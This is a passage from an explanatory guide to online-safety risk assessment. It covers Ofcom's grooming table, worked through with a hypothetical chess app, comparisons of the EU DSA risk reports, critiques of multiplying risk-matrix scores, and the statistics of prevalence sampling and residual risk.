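- systems for selecting and showing advertisements
- data-related practices

They must also analyse deliberate manipulation of the service, for example through fake accounts or bots, and the rapid and wide spread of illegal content. Finally, they must account for regional and linguistic differences, because a moderation system that works well in German may, for example, miss Maltese slang for a drug.

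Ofcom's questions mainly cover what a service is and what people can do on it, while the EU factors concern how the company operates it. The two methods differ most clearly in how they treat content moderation. In Ofcom's, moderation is mostly a control, which a provider considers after identifying its risk factors. In the EU's, it is one of the factors from the start, so the provider has to consider how moderation could make things worse, for instance by silencing a victim who describes her abuse. A company that merges the two methods could count the same weak moderation twice, once as a factor that raises the risk and again as a control that fails to lower it.

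The Board's report applies the EU factors broadly. Under each risk it gives examples of what makes the risk worse, including AI systems, design features and policies on paying creators, none of which has its own entry in Article 34(2). For example, sellers of banned goods reappear under new identities, dealers use emojis to get past moderators, and generative AI lets dishonest sellers produce convincing reviews in bulk. AI assessments add factors that neither law lists, such as the capabilities of a general-purpose model or, in the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, the setting in which a system works.

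### Ofcom's grooming table applied to a chess app

Ofcom leaves providers to judge how their risk factors combine for most harms, but it supplies a table of conditions for grooming. As an example, a hypothetical chess app has 300,000 monthly UK users and is open to anyone over 10. Opponents can chat privately during and after a game. Profiles show a nickname, a playing strength and a cartoon animal. The app never suggests friends, and it hides friend lists. Users can comment on published games, and schools can set up clubs whose members are visible to everyone. Nobody has ever reported grooming on the app.

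The table begins with evidence that grooming has already occurred. If it has occurred to a significant extent, Ofcom normally expects a high grade whatever the service's features. The evidence could come from complaints, moderation results, charities or the police. There is no such evidence for the chess app, so its grade depends on its features.

The app meets the next condition, which is that children can access the service. Ofcom wants providers to count children outside the UK too, because a grooming offence under UK law can have a victim abroad. The condition after that is one-to-one communication with children. The app meets this one because its chat lets an adult write privately to a child, though its makers might think of the chat as part of the game and not as a messaging function.

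The app now needs to meet only one of four further conditions to be high risk:

1. *The service includes children when it prompts users to expand their networks.* It makes no such prompts.
2. *Users can see children in other people's lists of connections.* The lists are hidden.
3. *Profiles or groups may let others work out that a user is probably a child.* The cartoon animals give nothing away, but membership of the Oakfield Primary School Chess Club does.
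4. *The service has "a lot" of six further factors.* The six are being a social media, messaging or gaming service, and having livestreaming, encrypted messages or comments. The app has two, gaming and comments.

The school clubs alone make the app high risk, unless the company has "strong reasons" for a lower grade. One such reason might be that opponents can send each other only preset phrases like "good game".

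If the company hides who belongs to each club, the app no longer meets any of the four conditions, but having "several" of the six further factors could still make it medium risk. Ofcom doesn't say how many count as several, so the app's two may or may not be enough. The conditions for a low grade don't settle the matter either. Without comprehensive safeguards, the app can be low risk only if it has no evidence of grooming and "no or few" factors associated with it, and this wording is not limited to the six. The app has at least six of the 16 grooming factors in the Risk Profile: gaming, child users, user profiles, user groups, direct messages and comments. Six out of 16 is harder to call "few" than two out of six. Ofcom tells providers to choose the higher level when the evidence is inconclusive, so medium is the safer answer.

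If the company also removed private chat, the app's features alone would no longer point to high or medium risk, and the company could reasonably argue for low. Under this table, the app could be rated negligible only if the company kept children out altogether. The company also learns something more useful than its risk level, which is that hiding the club lists takes almost no effort and removes the one feature that had made the app high risk.

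### Correlation, counting and new harms

A risk factor may be correlated with a harm without causing it. Ofcom links social media services with all 18 kinds of illegal harm, but acknowledges that this may be partly because researchers have studied social media more than other services. Another possible reason is that social media services offer many functions. If those functions cause the harm, "social media service" is only a label for services with many of them. Similarly, gaming services may appear among the risk factors for grooming mainly because children play games.

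A correlation between a feature and a harm is reason enough to investigate when a team is looking for risks. Whether the feature causes the harm matters more when the team chooses what to change, because removing a feature that merely accompanies grooming would inconvenience users and protect no one. Some risk factors can also reduce harm. Commenters can warn others about a scam or talk someone out of self-harm, and anonymity protects whistle-blowers as well as drug dealers.

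Ofcom explains how each factor can lead to the harm and has providers check the factors against evidence from their own services. In one of its examples, a provider has several factors for a harm but finds almost no sign of it in its basic evidence. Ofcom expects that provider to gather better evidence before choosing a grade. Ofcom's explanations make most of the factors believable as causes, but the Risk Profiles give no estimate of how much any factor raises a risk. A provider can't tell, for example, whether direct messages matter twice or twenty times as much as comments.

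Ofcom says that the more risk factors a service has for a harm, the more likely that harm ordinarily is, and suggests that providers look at the proportion of factors they have. It links 16 factors with grooming, nine with intimate image abuse and four with extreme pornography. A service with two relevant factors would therefore have an eighth of those for grooming but half of those for extreme pornography. Ofcom recognises that harms with more available evidence may have more factors, so the proportion depends partly on how much research exists on each harm.

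Counting risk factors also ignores how they combine. Suppose two services are open to children. The first has only three of the 16 grooming factors: child users, profiles that show their ages, and direct messages. The second is a public forum with ten, including livestreams, comments, location sharing and friend suggestions, but no private messaging. The forum looks far more dangerous by count, but the first service is high risk under the grooming table because an adult there can find a child and then speak to that child privately.

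However, the table may not give the forum a risk level. Without private communication, the forum's features don't make it high or medium risk, and with ten factors it qualifies as low risk only if it has comprehensive safeguards. Ofcom tells providers not to apply its tables mechanically and to consider the "combined effect" of factors, not just their number. The European Board for Digital Services likewise says companies should consider factors individually and in combination. The advice is sensible, but only Ofcom turns it into specific conditions, and only for grooming and two forms of child sexual abuse material. For fraud or intimate image abuse, a provider has to work out for itself which combinations are dangerous.

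Fixed lists also go out of date. None of Ofcom's 23 questions mentions AI, so a social media service could add a tool that undresses people in photographs and still give the same answers as before. The rules on significant changes and on other illegal content can still apply to the tool. Providers must also look for risky characteristics that the Risk Profiles leave out, and Ofcom must keep the Register and the Profiles up to date. All of this works only if someone at the company recognises that the new tool is dangerous, which the list was meant to help them do.

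The risk areas in the Digital Services Act cover "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on the interests it names, so a new harm seldom falls outside them. But a phrase as broad as "physical and mental well-being" gives a team no particular reason to think of any specific source of harm, such as AI tools that digitally undress people.

The MIT database takes in new risks by adding more frameworks. Its first version, released in August 2024, drew on 43. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, reported at the time that even the most thorough single framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records three later expansions, the latest of which added nine frameworks, including one on AI scientists and another on robots. But because the database is compiled from published lists, it can include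 a new risk only after someone else has described it. Most companies also could not use the whole database. Pairing 1,700 risks with just 20 factors would produce 34,000 combinations, while Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that a comprehensive audit typically covers between 10 and 30 of their subcategories.

Laws change even more slowly. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a category for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, and compared 18 frameworks with it. They found that every binding framework on AI had been finalised before or while agents came into use, and that only a few recent, non-binding ones covered agents directly. When Eticas knows of a mechanism but has no test for it, it keeps the mechanism in the record as an empty slot, so an auditor can see what nobody has checked.

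Another way to find gaps in a list is to compare it with real incidents. Huwyler sorted 133 AI incidents reported between May and November 2025 and found a category for every one. Misuse accounted for 61% of them and unreliable outputs for 27%. This is limited evidence that the list is complete, because a category as wide as "misuse" can hold almost anything, and Huwyler had already used the same incident database to decide which threats to prioritise. Bias and the gradual loss of accuracy hardly appeared, probably because companies seldom make such failures public. A list built only from reported incidents would therefore cover deepfakes, which victims and journalists can see, better than hiring systems that reject the wrong people without anyone noticing.

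## Rating likelihood and severity

Once a team has listed its risks, it has to decide which ones matter most. In principle, it can calculate each risk's *expected harm*, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its magnitude. Suppose that in a year 1 in 50 users of a marketplace app loses £60 to a fake concert ticket, and 1 in 10,000 loses £20,000 to a fake investment (the figures are invented). The expected loss per user is £1.20 from tickets and £2 from investments, so the investment fraud is the bigger problem even though it is 200 times rarer.

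This calculation needs a probability and a common unit, and safety teams often have neither. A feature that hasn't launched has no record from which to estimate a probability. Fraud can be measured well enough in pounds, but there is no agreed unit for comparing a lost deposit with the grooming of a child.

### The risk matrix

A *risk matrix* replaces the missing numbers with levels. It is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, each usually rated from 1 to 5. The team picks a level for each, multiplies the two, and deals first with the risks that score highest. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, gives sample definitions for the ends of each scale. A likelihood of 1 is a chance below 1%, and 5 is a chance above 90%. A severity of 1 is a mild inconvenience to the user, and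 5 is a death or more than $10 million in financial damage.

Whoever writes such definitions has to decide which harms are equally bad, in this case a death and a loss of $10 million. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, points out that this decision has no single correct answer.

Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people use matrices to state how large a risk is, rank risks, justify a proposal, and show that a control has worked by rating the risk again afterwards. A flaw in the scoring therefore affects both what people choose to fix and whether they judge the fix to have succeeded.

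### What makes a harm severe

Under the UN's guidance on business and human rights, the severity of a harm depends on its *scale* (how grave it is), *scope* (how many people it affects) and *remediability* (how far it can be put right). Suppose an app wrongly suspends 50,000 accounts for a day and also reveals a woman's new address to her violent former husband. The suspensions have a wide scope, but they are minor and easy to reverse. The leak affects only one person, but it may lead to her death and can't be undone.

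Platforms use these words in different ways. Google's (2024) Digital Services Act assessment defines severity by scope and remediability alone, closely following the examples in the Act's Recital 79. It considers effects on physical, mental and financial wellbeing when judging whether a remedy is possible. This could underrate a serious but reversible harm, such as the theft of savings that a bank refunds months later. X (2025) uses all three criteria but swaps two names, so "scope" reflects the gravity of the harm when it affects vulnerable groups and "scale" means how many users in the EU the content reaches. The World Economic Forum treats scale, severity and impact as separate when it asks companies how they evaluate them.

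*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) describes further variations in the 2024 reports. Meta considers scope, the nature of the impact and which groups it affects. TikTok considers these too and adds "scale", meaning whether the effect is on individuals or on society more broadly. LinkedIn borrowed from environmental impact assessment, according to Lawfare, and looked at which systems a risk affects, such as the political system or the environment. Comparing uses of "large scale" across these reports therefore requires checking each company's definition.

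Google follows the UN guidance in putting severity before probability, and weights its ratings so that a severe but unlikely risk gets higher priority than a mild but likely one. Its description of the method doesn't give the weights, but a simple example shows the effect. If severity and likelihood are each rated from 1 to 5 and then multiplied, a risk with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, and so does a risk with severity 1 and likelihood 5. If the two ratings are instead added, with severity counted twice, the severe risk scores 11 and the mild one scores 7.

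The moral argument for this is that small harms can add up without limit in a calculation of expected harm. If enough users find an age check annoying, their irritation could outweigh the abuse of a child whom the check would have protected. Someone who starts from human rights will say that other people's convenience can't override the child's claim to protection. The practical argument is that a company can correct a misjudgment later only if the harm is reversible.

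A company that always put severity first would spend its whole budget on the worst harm anyone could imagine, however unlikely, and none on more likely harms such as fraud. Companies therefore have to give likelihood some weight, and the guidance leaves them to decide how much.

### Ofcom's General Risk Level Table

For most kinds of illegal content, Ofcom describes what a service at each risk level tends to look like, and the provider looks for the closest match. Ofcom doesn't ask providers to multiply scores.

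| Level | Signs in the likelihood of the harm | Signs in its impact |
|---|---|---|
| High | Significant evidence that users encounter the content or are very likely to; or many risk factors and no effective safeguards | A substantial amount of the content, or actual harm to many people, despite existing controls; a severe effect, even on a few people; broad scope to affect many people, which is more likely above 7 million monthly UK users |
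| Medium | Some evidence that users encounter the content or are likely to; or several risk factors and safeguards that the provider can't show to be effective | A moderate amount of the content, or actual harm to a moderate number of people; a moderate effect; some scope to affect many people, which is more likely between 700,000 and 7 million monthly UK users |
| Low | No evidence of the harm and few or no risk factors; or comprehensive safeguards that evidence shows to be very effective | Occasional cases that affect very few people and are not severe |
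| Negligible | The harm is impossible or extremely unlikely | No separate test |

A service can belong at a level even if it meets only some of the conditions, and some conditions count more than others. Evidence of a substantial amount of illegal content, or of actual harm to many people, normally puts a service at the high level. The thresholds for user numbers, roughly 1% and 10% of the UK population, count for much less. Ofcom says the potential to affect many people is not necessarily a strong indicator by itself.

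If a harm is severe, even a small number of cases rules out a low grade. A provider that has taken every applicable measure in the Codes of Practice may still not qualify for a low grade, because the grade depends on whether the measures work. The negligible grade applies regardless of all the other conditions, including size, but a service with some of the relevant risk factors normally needs comprehensive evidence to claim it.

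Ofcom expects likelihood and impact to rise and fall together in many cases, partly because, under its definitions, the amount of illegal content on a service affects both. When they diverge, the provider has to form an overall view. Ofcom prefers the higher level in doubtful cases because underestimating the risk could lead to harm. Overestimating it mainly means that the provider has to take more of the measures in the Codes, but users may also have more of their posts scanned and mistakenly removed. And if a cautious provider rated everything high, its grades would no longer help it decide what to do first.

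The table's main weakness is that Ofcom puts no figures on "substantial", "moderate" or "significant", so two honest providers with the same 300 complaints could choose different levels. The only figures are the thresholds for user numbers, which Ofcom itself treats as weak evidence.

### Ofcom's invented services

Ofcom supplies hypothetical examples to help providers calibrate their judgement. Nine of them use the general table:

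| Harm | Service | Monthly UK users | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Online marketplace | Over 5 million | High | Many reports of suspect or undelivered goods, and outside research that agrees |
| Fraud | Event ticketing | About 200,000 | Medium | A few buyers tricked each month, with tickets of fairly low value |
| Fraud | Small game with chat | About 15,000 | Low | No complaints of fraud and few risk factors |
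| Controlling or coercive behaviour | Social media | About 10 million | High | Some complaints, many risk factors, and possibly many unreported cases |
| Hate | Video platform | About 10 million | High | A tiny share of views, but a large number of them |
| Hate | Team game with voice chat | Over 500,000 | Medium | Tens of incidents a month, each heard by few people |
| Hate | Publisher's book club | About 5,000 | Low | A couple of incidents in many years |
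| Suicide and self-harm | Support forum | 50,000 | High | A substantial number of incidents, with potentially severe effects |
| Suicide and self-harm | Travel search engine | About 10 million | Negligible | No apparent way for such content to show up |

For five of the nine services, user numbers alone would give a different risk level. The marketplace is in the medium band by size but is high risk. The ticket seller and the team game are too small for the medium band but are still medium risk. The support forum has less than a hundredth of the users that Ofcom associates with high risk, but its users are already thinking about suicide. The travel search engine is as large as the video platform, but its provider can see no way a search for flights and hotels could return illegal suicide content.

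The video platform, with its good safety measures and its 100,000 hateful views a month (at the 100 views per user assumed earlier), is the most instructive case. If the book club had the same 0.01% rate and its members viewed as many items each, it would have 50. To get down to 50, the video platform would have to cut its rate by a further factor of 2,000. (The rate counts content that breaks the platform's own rules, which may not be the same as illegal hate.)

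An average user of the video platform would see hateful content about once every 100 months. The risk is therefore low for each user but high for the service as a whole. Ofcom grades the whole service, which makes sense for a regulator that wants the most effort where the most harm occurs. But this means a very large service can hardly ever get out of the high grade for a common harm like hate. If the platform had cut its rate from 1% to 0.01%, it would have prevented 99% of the exposure and still kept the same grade.

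The examples also show that a provider's rating depends heavily on how it interprets a lack of reports. The team game's provider believes that unreported hate is rare, because teams usually include strangers and several players tend to report the same incident. The social media service can't assume this about coercive behaviour, because a woman whose partner reads her messages is unlikely to report him. Its provider therefore allows for the possibility that the true number of cases is much higher than the number reported.

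Ofcom warns providers not to justify their own grades by comparison with these services. The examples leave out things a real assessment needs, such as how accurate the information is and how confident the provider is in its safeguards.

### The scales in the 2024 EU reports

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider severity and probability but sets no scale, and Google says it developed its method "absent regulatory guidance". Watolla compared the scales that social media platforms used in their 2024 reports. Google had no scale for either severity or likelihood. For severity, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest used four, and Meta, TikTok, X and LinkedIn used five. For likelihood, Snapchat used three levels, and Pinterest, TikTok, X and LinkedIn used four.

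A severity of 3 is therefore the highest level at Snapchat, the second highest at Pinterest and the middle one at TikTok. Final grades are no easier to compare. Pinterest gave the spread of illegal content one overall rating, with a probability of 2 ("possible") and a severity of 3 ("significant"). That made the inherent risk medium, and the residual risk was low. Meta rated several kinds of illegal content separately, in numbered tiers:

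| | Facebook, inherent | Facebook, residual | Instagram, inherent | Instagram, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On Facebook, child abuse images and pirated films end up in the same risk tier. The grades alone don't show whether Meta's controls on child abuse images are strong enough to justify this, or whether the tiers are too broad to show an important difference. The numbering can also mislead, because X numbers its tiers in the opposite order from Meta. X's Tier 1 contains critical and high residual risks, and its Tier 3 contains low and negligible ones.

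The platforms also divide their risks differently. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* reports that Meta assessed 122 separate risks in its first round. Google's 2024 assessment used 42 "risk statements", three of them only for its app store, while X's *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2023* (2023) covered 15 areas. These choices can change the ratings. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* explains that describing risks in more detail produces more of them, each with lower ratings. Suppose a company puts the chance of a serious fraud wave at 10% a year. If it splits fraud into ten types with a 1% chance each, every type may drop a level on the likelihood scale, even though fraud overall is just as likely.

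Some companies base their ratings on a lot of data, but that data can be misleading. X uses the number of user reports as a rough guide to how far each kind of harmful content reaches, and most reports concern hateful conduct, abuse and violent content. X acknowledges that users may report some kinds of violation more often than others. Child abuse images could be greatly underreported, since people who exchange them in private have a strong reason not to report them.

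Published thresholds would make the grades easier to check. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), a review by the civil society organisation ECNL, found that platforms generally list their criteria for severity but don't explain what separates one level from the next. TikTok, for instance, rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without showing how severe or likely the effect on each right was. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that auditors, too, had largely taken their own approaches. A company's own unpublished scale can still help it track a risk from year to year if it keeps the definitions the same.

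### Errors from multiplying levels

The best-known critic of risk matrices is Tony Cox, who published "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" in 2008. His argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that each level on both scales is ten times the one below it:

| Level | Severity (units of harm) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10% |
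| 5 | 10,000 | 100% |

A rare disaster with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5 × 1 = 5. An occasional nuisance with severity 2 and likelihood 3 scores 2 × 3 = 6, so it ranks higher in the matrix and the company deals with it first. But the expected harm of the disaster is 10,000 × 0.01% = 1 unit, ten times that of the nuisance, which is 10 × 1% = 0.1 units.

*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, sets two basic requirements for any such score. Similar risks should get the same score, and risks with the same score should be similar. Multiplying severity by likelihood on the scales above meets neither requirement. Severity 5 with likelihood 1, severity 4 with likelihood 2, and severity 3 with likelihood 3 all have an expected harm of 1 unit, but they score 5, 8 and 9. Severity 4 with likelihood 1 and severity 2 with likelihood 2 both score 4, although the first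 has ten times the expected harm. In the paper's example, which uses values like those found in standards, risks with the same score can differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

This happens because the levels are exponents. Severity level *S* stands for 10^(*S* − 1) units of harm, and likelihood level *L* stands for a probability of 10^(*L* − 5). Multiplying these gives an expected harm of 10^(*S* + *L* − 6), which depends on the sum of the levels, not their product. If the company added the levels, the disaster would score 6 and the nuisance 5, which is the right order. Adding works only if every step on both scales multiplies the quantity by the same factor, and many scales aren't built that way.

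Adding the ratings also doesn't fix the problem that each level covers a wide range. On the sample AI scale described earlier, every probability below 1% is likelihood 1, and one death and 10,000 deaths are both severity 5. A system with a 1 in 200 chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of 50 deaths, while one with a one in a million chance of killing one person has an expected toll of 0.000001. Both are rated likelihood 1 and severity 5, so they get the same score whether the ratings are added or multiplied. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who still uses matrices, acknowledges Cox's conclusion that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

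Cox shows that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst harms are also the rarest. The disaster and the nuisance fit this pattern. The multiplied score ranks them in the wrong order every time, while a coin toss would get the order right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, notes that such correlations are quite common in practice. They are probably common online, where insults are frequent and mostly minor, while grooming is much rarer and far more serious.

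The human rights approach deliberately departs from ranking by expected harm, moving rare, severe harms up the list. Multiplying the levels tends to push those harms down, so the human rights approach does not justify it. A company that multiplies its levels and also says it puts severity first should check that its scores reflect that priority.

### The defence of matrices and the alternatives

Supporters mostly defend matrices as a way to prompt discussion. Talbot finds them very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting data, though he warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric vertical take-off aircraft, also credits matrices with promoting robust discussion, and builds a modified version to address their weaknesses. *Risk assessment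 at AGI companies* strongly recommends them to AI developers because they are easy to use and let a company compare a catastrophic risk from AI with its ordinary risks.

Most of these advantages come from the grid and the discussion around it. If an engineer rates a risk's likelihood as 2 and a child safety specialist rates it as 4, discussing the difference is useful even if no one multiplies likelihood by severity.

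Teams that use a matrix when data are scarce still have to estimate likelihood, although the matrix's levels make the estimate less visible. On the sample AI scale, a team that chooses likelihood 1 has asserted that the chance is below 1%, and it needs some grounds for that. This weakens the case of supporters who also recommend matrices for scarce data, a recommendation that *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes before arguing against matrices.

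A matrix can still be useful for a first sort. Cox proposed a minimum standard called *weak consistency*, which requires every risk in the top band to be larger than every risk in the bottom band. Multiplied scores can meet this standard on the tenfold scales above. If the company treats scores of 15 or more as urgent and scores of 4 or less as minor, the smallest urgent risk has an expected harm of 100 units and the largest minor risk has 0.1. The mistakes occur among the scores in between, so the company needs to examine those risks more closely before ranking them.

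When the likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests rating *vulnerability* instead, for example as high, medium or low. A company may not know how often offenders will try to misuse a new voice-cloning tool, but it may know that it has no way of detecting them.

A company can also keep a scoring system and test it. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) observes that simple scoring models can outperform intuition if someone checks their predictions against what happens, and that many organisations never do. For online safety, this would mean checking after a year whether the features rated high had produced more victims than those rated low. The blog also recommends multi-attribute utility theory, a method based on logical axioms in which decision-makers state how much each kind of outcome matters to them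 and apply those values consistently. This makes the trade-off between a death and $10 million explicit, though the choice remains just as difficult.

The most thorough alternative is to go back to numbers and state how uncertain they are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* argues for quantitative ranges and probability distributions in place of levels. For example, a company that can't say how many children adults will groom through a new feature might still estimate a 70% chance of about 5 cases a year, a 25% chance of about 50, and a 5% chance of about 500, if offenders discover the feature and tell one another about it. The expected number is 3.5 + 12.5 + 25 = 41 cases a year. These inputs are guesses, and writing them as numbers doesn't make them better founded. But colleagues can now argue about each guess separately, and they can see that about three-fifths of the expected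 harm comes from the outcome the company considers least likely.

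## Evidence, existing controls and residual risk

To rate a risk, a company needs to know how often the harm happens, how badly it affects people and how much of it the existing controls prevent. It can rarely observe any of this directly, so it has to rely on complaints, tests, samples and outside research, all of which can be misleading.

### Ofcom's core and enhanced inputs

Ofcom sorts evidence into *core inputs* and *enhanced inputs*. It expects every provider to consider the core inputs, most of which a company already has. The enhanced inputs take more work. The examples below apply these inputs to the social media service that wants to add direct messages.

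| Set | Input | What the team could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Risk Profiles and the Register of Risks | Which of the service's features have helped groomers elsewhere |
| Core | User complaints and reports | How many children already report adults who pester them in public comments, and how long the company takes to act |
| Core | User data | How many users are under 18, and how old they are |
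| Core | Analysis of past incidents | How an adult who groomed a child last year found that child, and which safeguard failed |
| Core | Evidence from existing controls | How often the age check accepts an adult as a teenager |
| Core | Other information the company holds | Earlier assessments, referrals to the police, results of past experiments |
| Enhanced | Product tests | Whether a test account registered to an adult can find and message one registered to a child |
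| Enhanced | Results of moderation systems | How long harmful posts stay up and how far they spread |
| Enhanced | Internal and independent experts | How offenders have used private messages on similar services |
| Enhanced | Commissioned research | How teenagers react when a stranger writes to them |
| Enhanced | External audits | Whether the block on strangers works as documented |
| Enhanced | Users and groups that represent them | Why some children never press the report button |

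A provider that ignores a core input may fail to meet the Act's requirement for a "suitable and sufficient" assessment. The catch-all category of other information includes results from the *A/B tests* that many companies run, in which they give two groups of users different versions of a feature and compare what the groups do. A small company might not need to run such a test for its assessment, but if it already has the results, Ofcom expects it to consider them.

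Ofcom expects a provider to use enhanced inputs if its service has more than 7 million monthly UK users, if the service has several specific risk factors for a harm, or if the core inputs leave the provider unsure of the risk level. A provider whose core inputs confirm a harm can assign a risk level straight away, but one with the same risk factors and almost no sign of the harm has to gather more evidence. This makes sense for choosing a level, but a provider that stops early may not know which feature makes its risk high, and it will need to know that when it decides what to change.

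### Few complaints do not prove little harm

The number of complaints depends on how many people suffer a harm and what share of them complain. Suppose 1,000 children on a service receive a sexual approach in a year and 2% report it, producing 20 complaints. The company then makes its report button easier to find, and 10% of the children report. Complaints rise to 100, and someone who looked only at complaints would conclude that the service had become five times as dangerous, although the number of approaches hasn't changed.

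For some harms, only a tiny share of cases may be reported. A child may not recognise grooming while it is happening, or may be too ashamed to report it. Someone without an account may have no way to report what they see. A company's design choices also affect this share. In October 2025, the European Commission accused Meta of giving Facebook and Instagram users no easy and accessible way to flag illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). If the Commission is right, a low number of reports on those services is partly due to the difficulty of reporting.

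Counts of what a company itself detects have a similar problem. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives over 2.6 million for the following quarter. The increase of roughly 30% could reflect more abuse, better detection or a change in what Meta reports, and it isn't possible to tell which from the totals alone.

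A company can estimate what share of harmed users report the harm by asking a random sample of users whether they experienced it and whether they reported it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that platforms use such surveys, and the combined results of their product experiments, in their risk assessments. Surveys have gaps too, because a child who hides grooming from a parent may not disclose it in a survey either.

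### How sampling works

A company can estimate the *prevalence* of harmful content, its share of all content or views, without relying on reports. It has people judge each item in a random sample, then calculates the share that breaks the rules.

The company first has to decide whether to sample posts or views. In a sample of posts, a video with one viewer counts as much as a video with a million. Sampling views counts each video in proportion to its views, which is closer to what users experience. The company also has to decide whether to sample before or after moderation, a distinction made in *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025). Samples taken before moderation show what people try to post, and samples taken after it show what gets through to users. Comparing the two shows roughly how much the company's moderation removes.

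Suppose a video service has 1 billion views a month. Its reviewers check 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 3 that show illegal content. The estimated prevalence is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 views of illegal content a month. But another sample of 10,000 might have contained 1 such view, or 6.

A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. For a rare harm, the calculation can start from the number of cases that samples of this size would contain on average:

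- If the average were 0.62, a sample would contain 3 or more cases only 2.5% of the time. This is the lower limit.
- If the average were 8.77, a sample would contain 3 or fewer cases only 2.5% of the time. This is the upper limit.

Dividing both limits by 10,000 gives a prevalence of about 0.006% to 0.088%, or 62,000 to 877,000 illegal views a month. The upper limit is 14 times the lower one, even though the reviewers watched 10,000 videos.

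This makes it hard to show that a control works. Suppose the company adds a new filter, and its next sample of 10,000 contains only one illegal view, down from three. The estimate has fallen by two-thirds, but if the four cases had been split at random between two equal samples, the second would have contained one or none about 31% of the time. Even an empty sample wouldn't prove much, because about 5% of samples this size would contain no illegal views if the true prevalence were still 0.03%.

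The margin of error that companies often use to describe a sample's quality can also mislead. Snapchat, the clearest of the platforms that Sekwenz and colleagues examined, takes random samples daily and reports a margin of ±5% at 95% confidence. If that means five percentage points, a sample of about 385 items is enough, but about nine times in ten it would contain no examples of a harm with a prevalence of 0.03%. If it means 5% of the estimate, the company would have to review about 5 million items to measure that harm.

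A cheaper approach is *stratified sampling*, which divides the content into groups, such as languages or types of post, and samples each group separately. The company can take more items from the groups where it expects problems, then weight the results to represent the whole service. Sekwenz and colleagues note that the method stops being useful when there are too many groups or the groups are too small.

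The confidence interval also accounts only for random sampling error, and not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless videos as illegal, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 false cases alongside the 3 real ones, and the estimate will be more than four times too high. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend that at least two people judge each item and that a panel of experts settle disagreements. Reviewers also need context, since a reply that merely agrees to a plan may be illegal because of what the plan involves.

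Sampling works better for public content than for grooming. To sample direct messages, the company would have to read private conversations, which it can't do if they are end-to-end encrypted. A single message asking a child about school may also look innocent even when it is part of grooming. So for direct messages, the company will have to rely more on surveys, known cases and tests of its controls.

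### What platforms and auditors disclose about their samples

Sekwenz and colleagues examined 19 risk assessment reports from the first round under the Digital Services Act and compared the methods of 15 platforms or groups of platforms. For 10 of them, including Facebook, Instagram and X, the sampling method was "not clear". YouTube estimates how many violations its systems miss by having people review random samples, but its report doesn't give the sample size or explain how YouTube calculated it. TikTok selects election-related content and looks at the most popular videos, which is a reasonable way to find election misinformation but can't show how common misinformation is on TikTok as a whole.

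The independent auditors the Act requires also use samples, some of them very small. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services among others, tests 25 cases when there are more than 250 to choose from. If it finds an exception, it tests at least 15 more. These samples are designed to check whether a procedure has a required feature, such as giving users an explanation for a removal, rather than to measure harm.

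Even for checking procedures, 25 cases can support only a modest conclusion. If a procedure fails 10% of the time, there is a 7% chance that all 25 cases will show no failure, and if it fails 5% of the time, that chance is 28%. On a platform that makes millions of decisions, a 5% failure rate would affect many people.

A company can also do well in an audit that doesn't measure whether its users are safer. Meta (2024) reported that its auditor found five exceptions across Facebook and Instagram. One was about missing context in its ad library, one was about recommendations in Facebook Dating, and three were about information missing from its transparency reports. These findings help readers judge Meta's compliance, but none is about how many abuse images its users see.

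### From inherent to residual risk

In the 2024 figures from Watolla, Meta's rating of Facebook's risk from child sexual abuse material falls from tier 5 to tier 2 once Meta counts its controls, and its rating for hate speech falls from tier 4 to tier 2. A reader would need several kinds of evidence to check these reductions.

Inherent risk is the hardest part to establish because Facebook without moderation doesn't exist. Meta could estimate it by sampling what people try to upload, but the sample would miss some offenders who stay away because they know about the filters. The inherent rating is therefore a judgement about a hypothetical service, and a company can make its controls look more effective by rating the inherent risk higher. Instagram's rating for abuse material drops less than Facebook's, from 4 to 2, but both services end up in the same tier, so the smaller drop doesn't mean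 that Instagram's controls are weaker.

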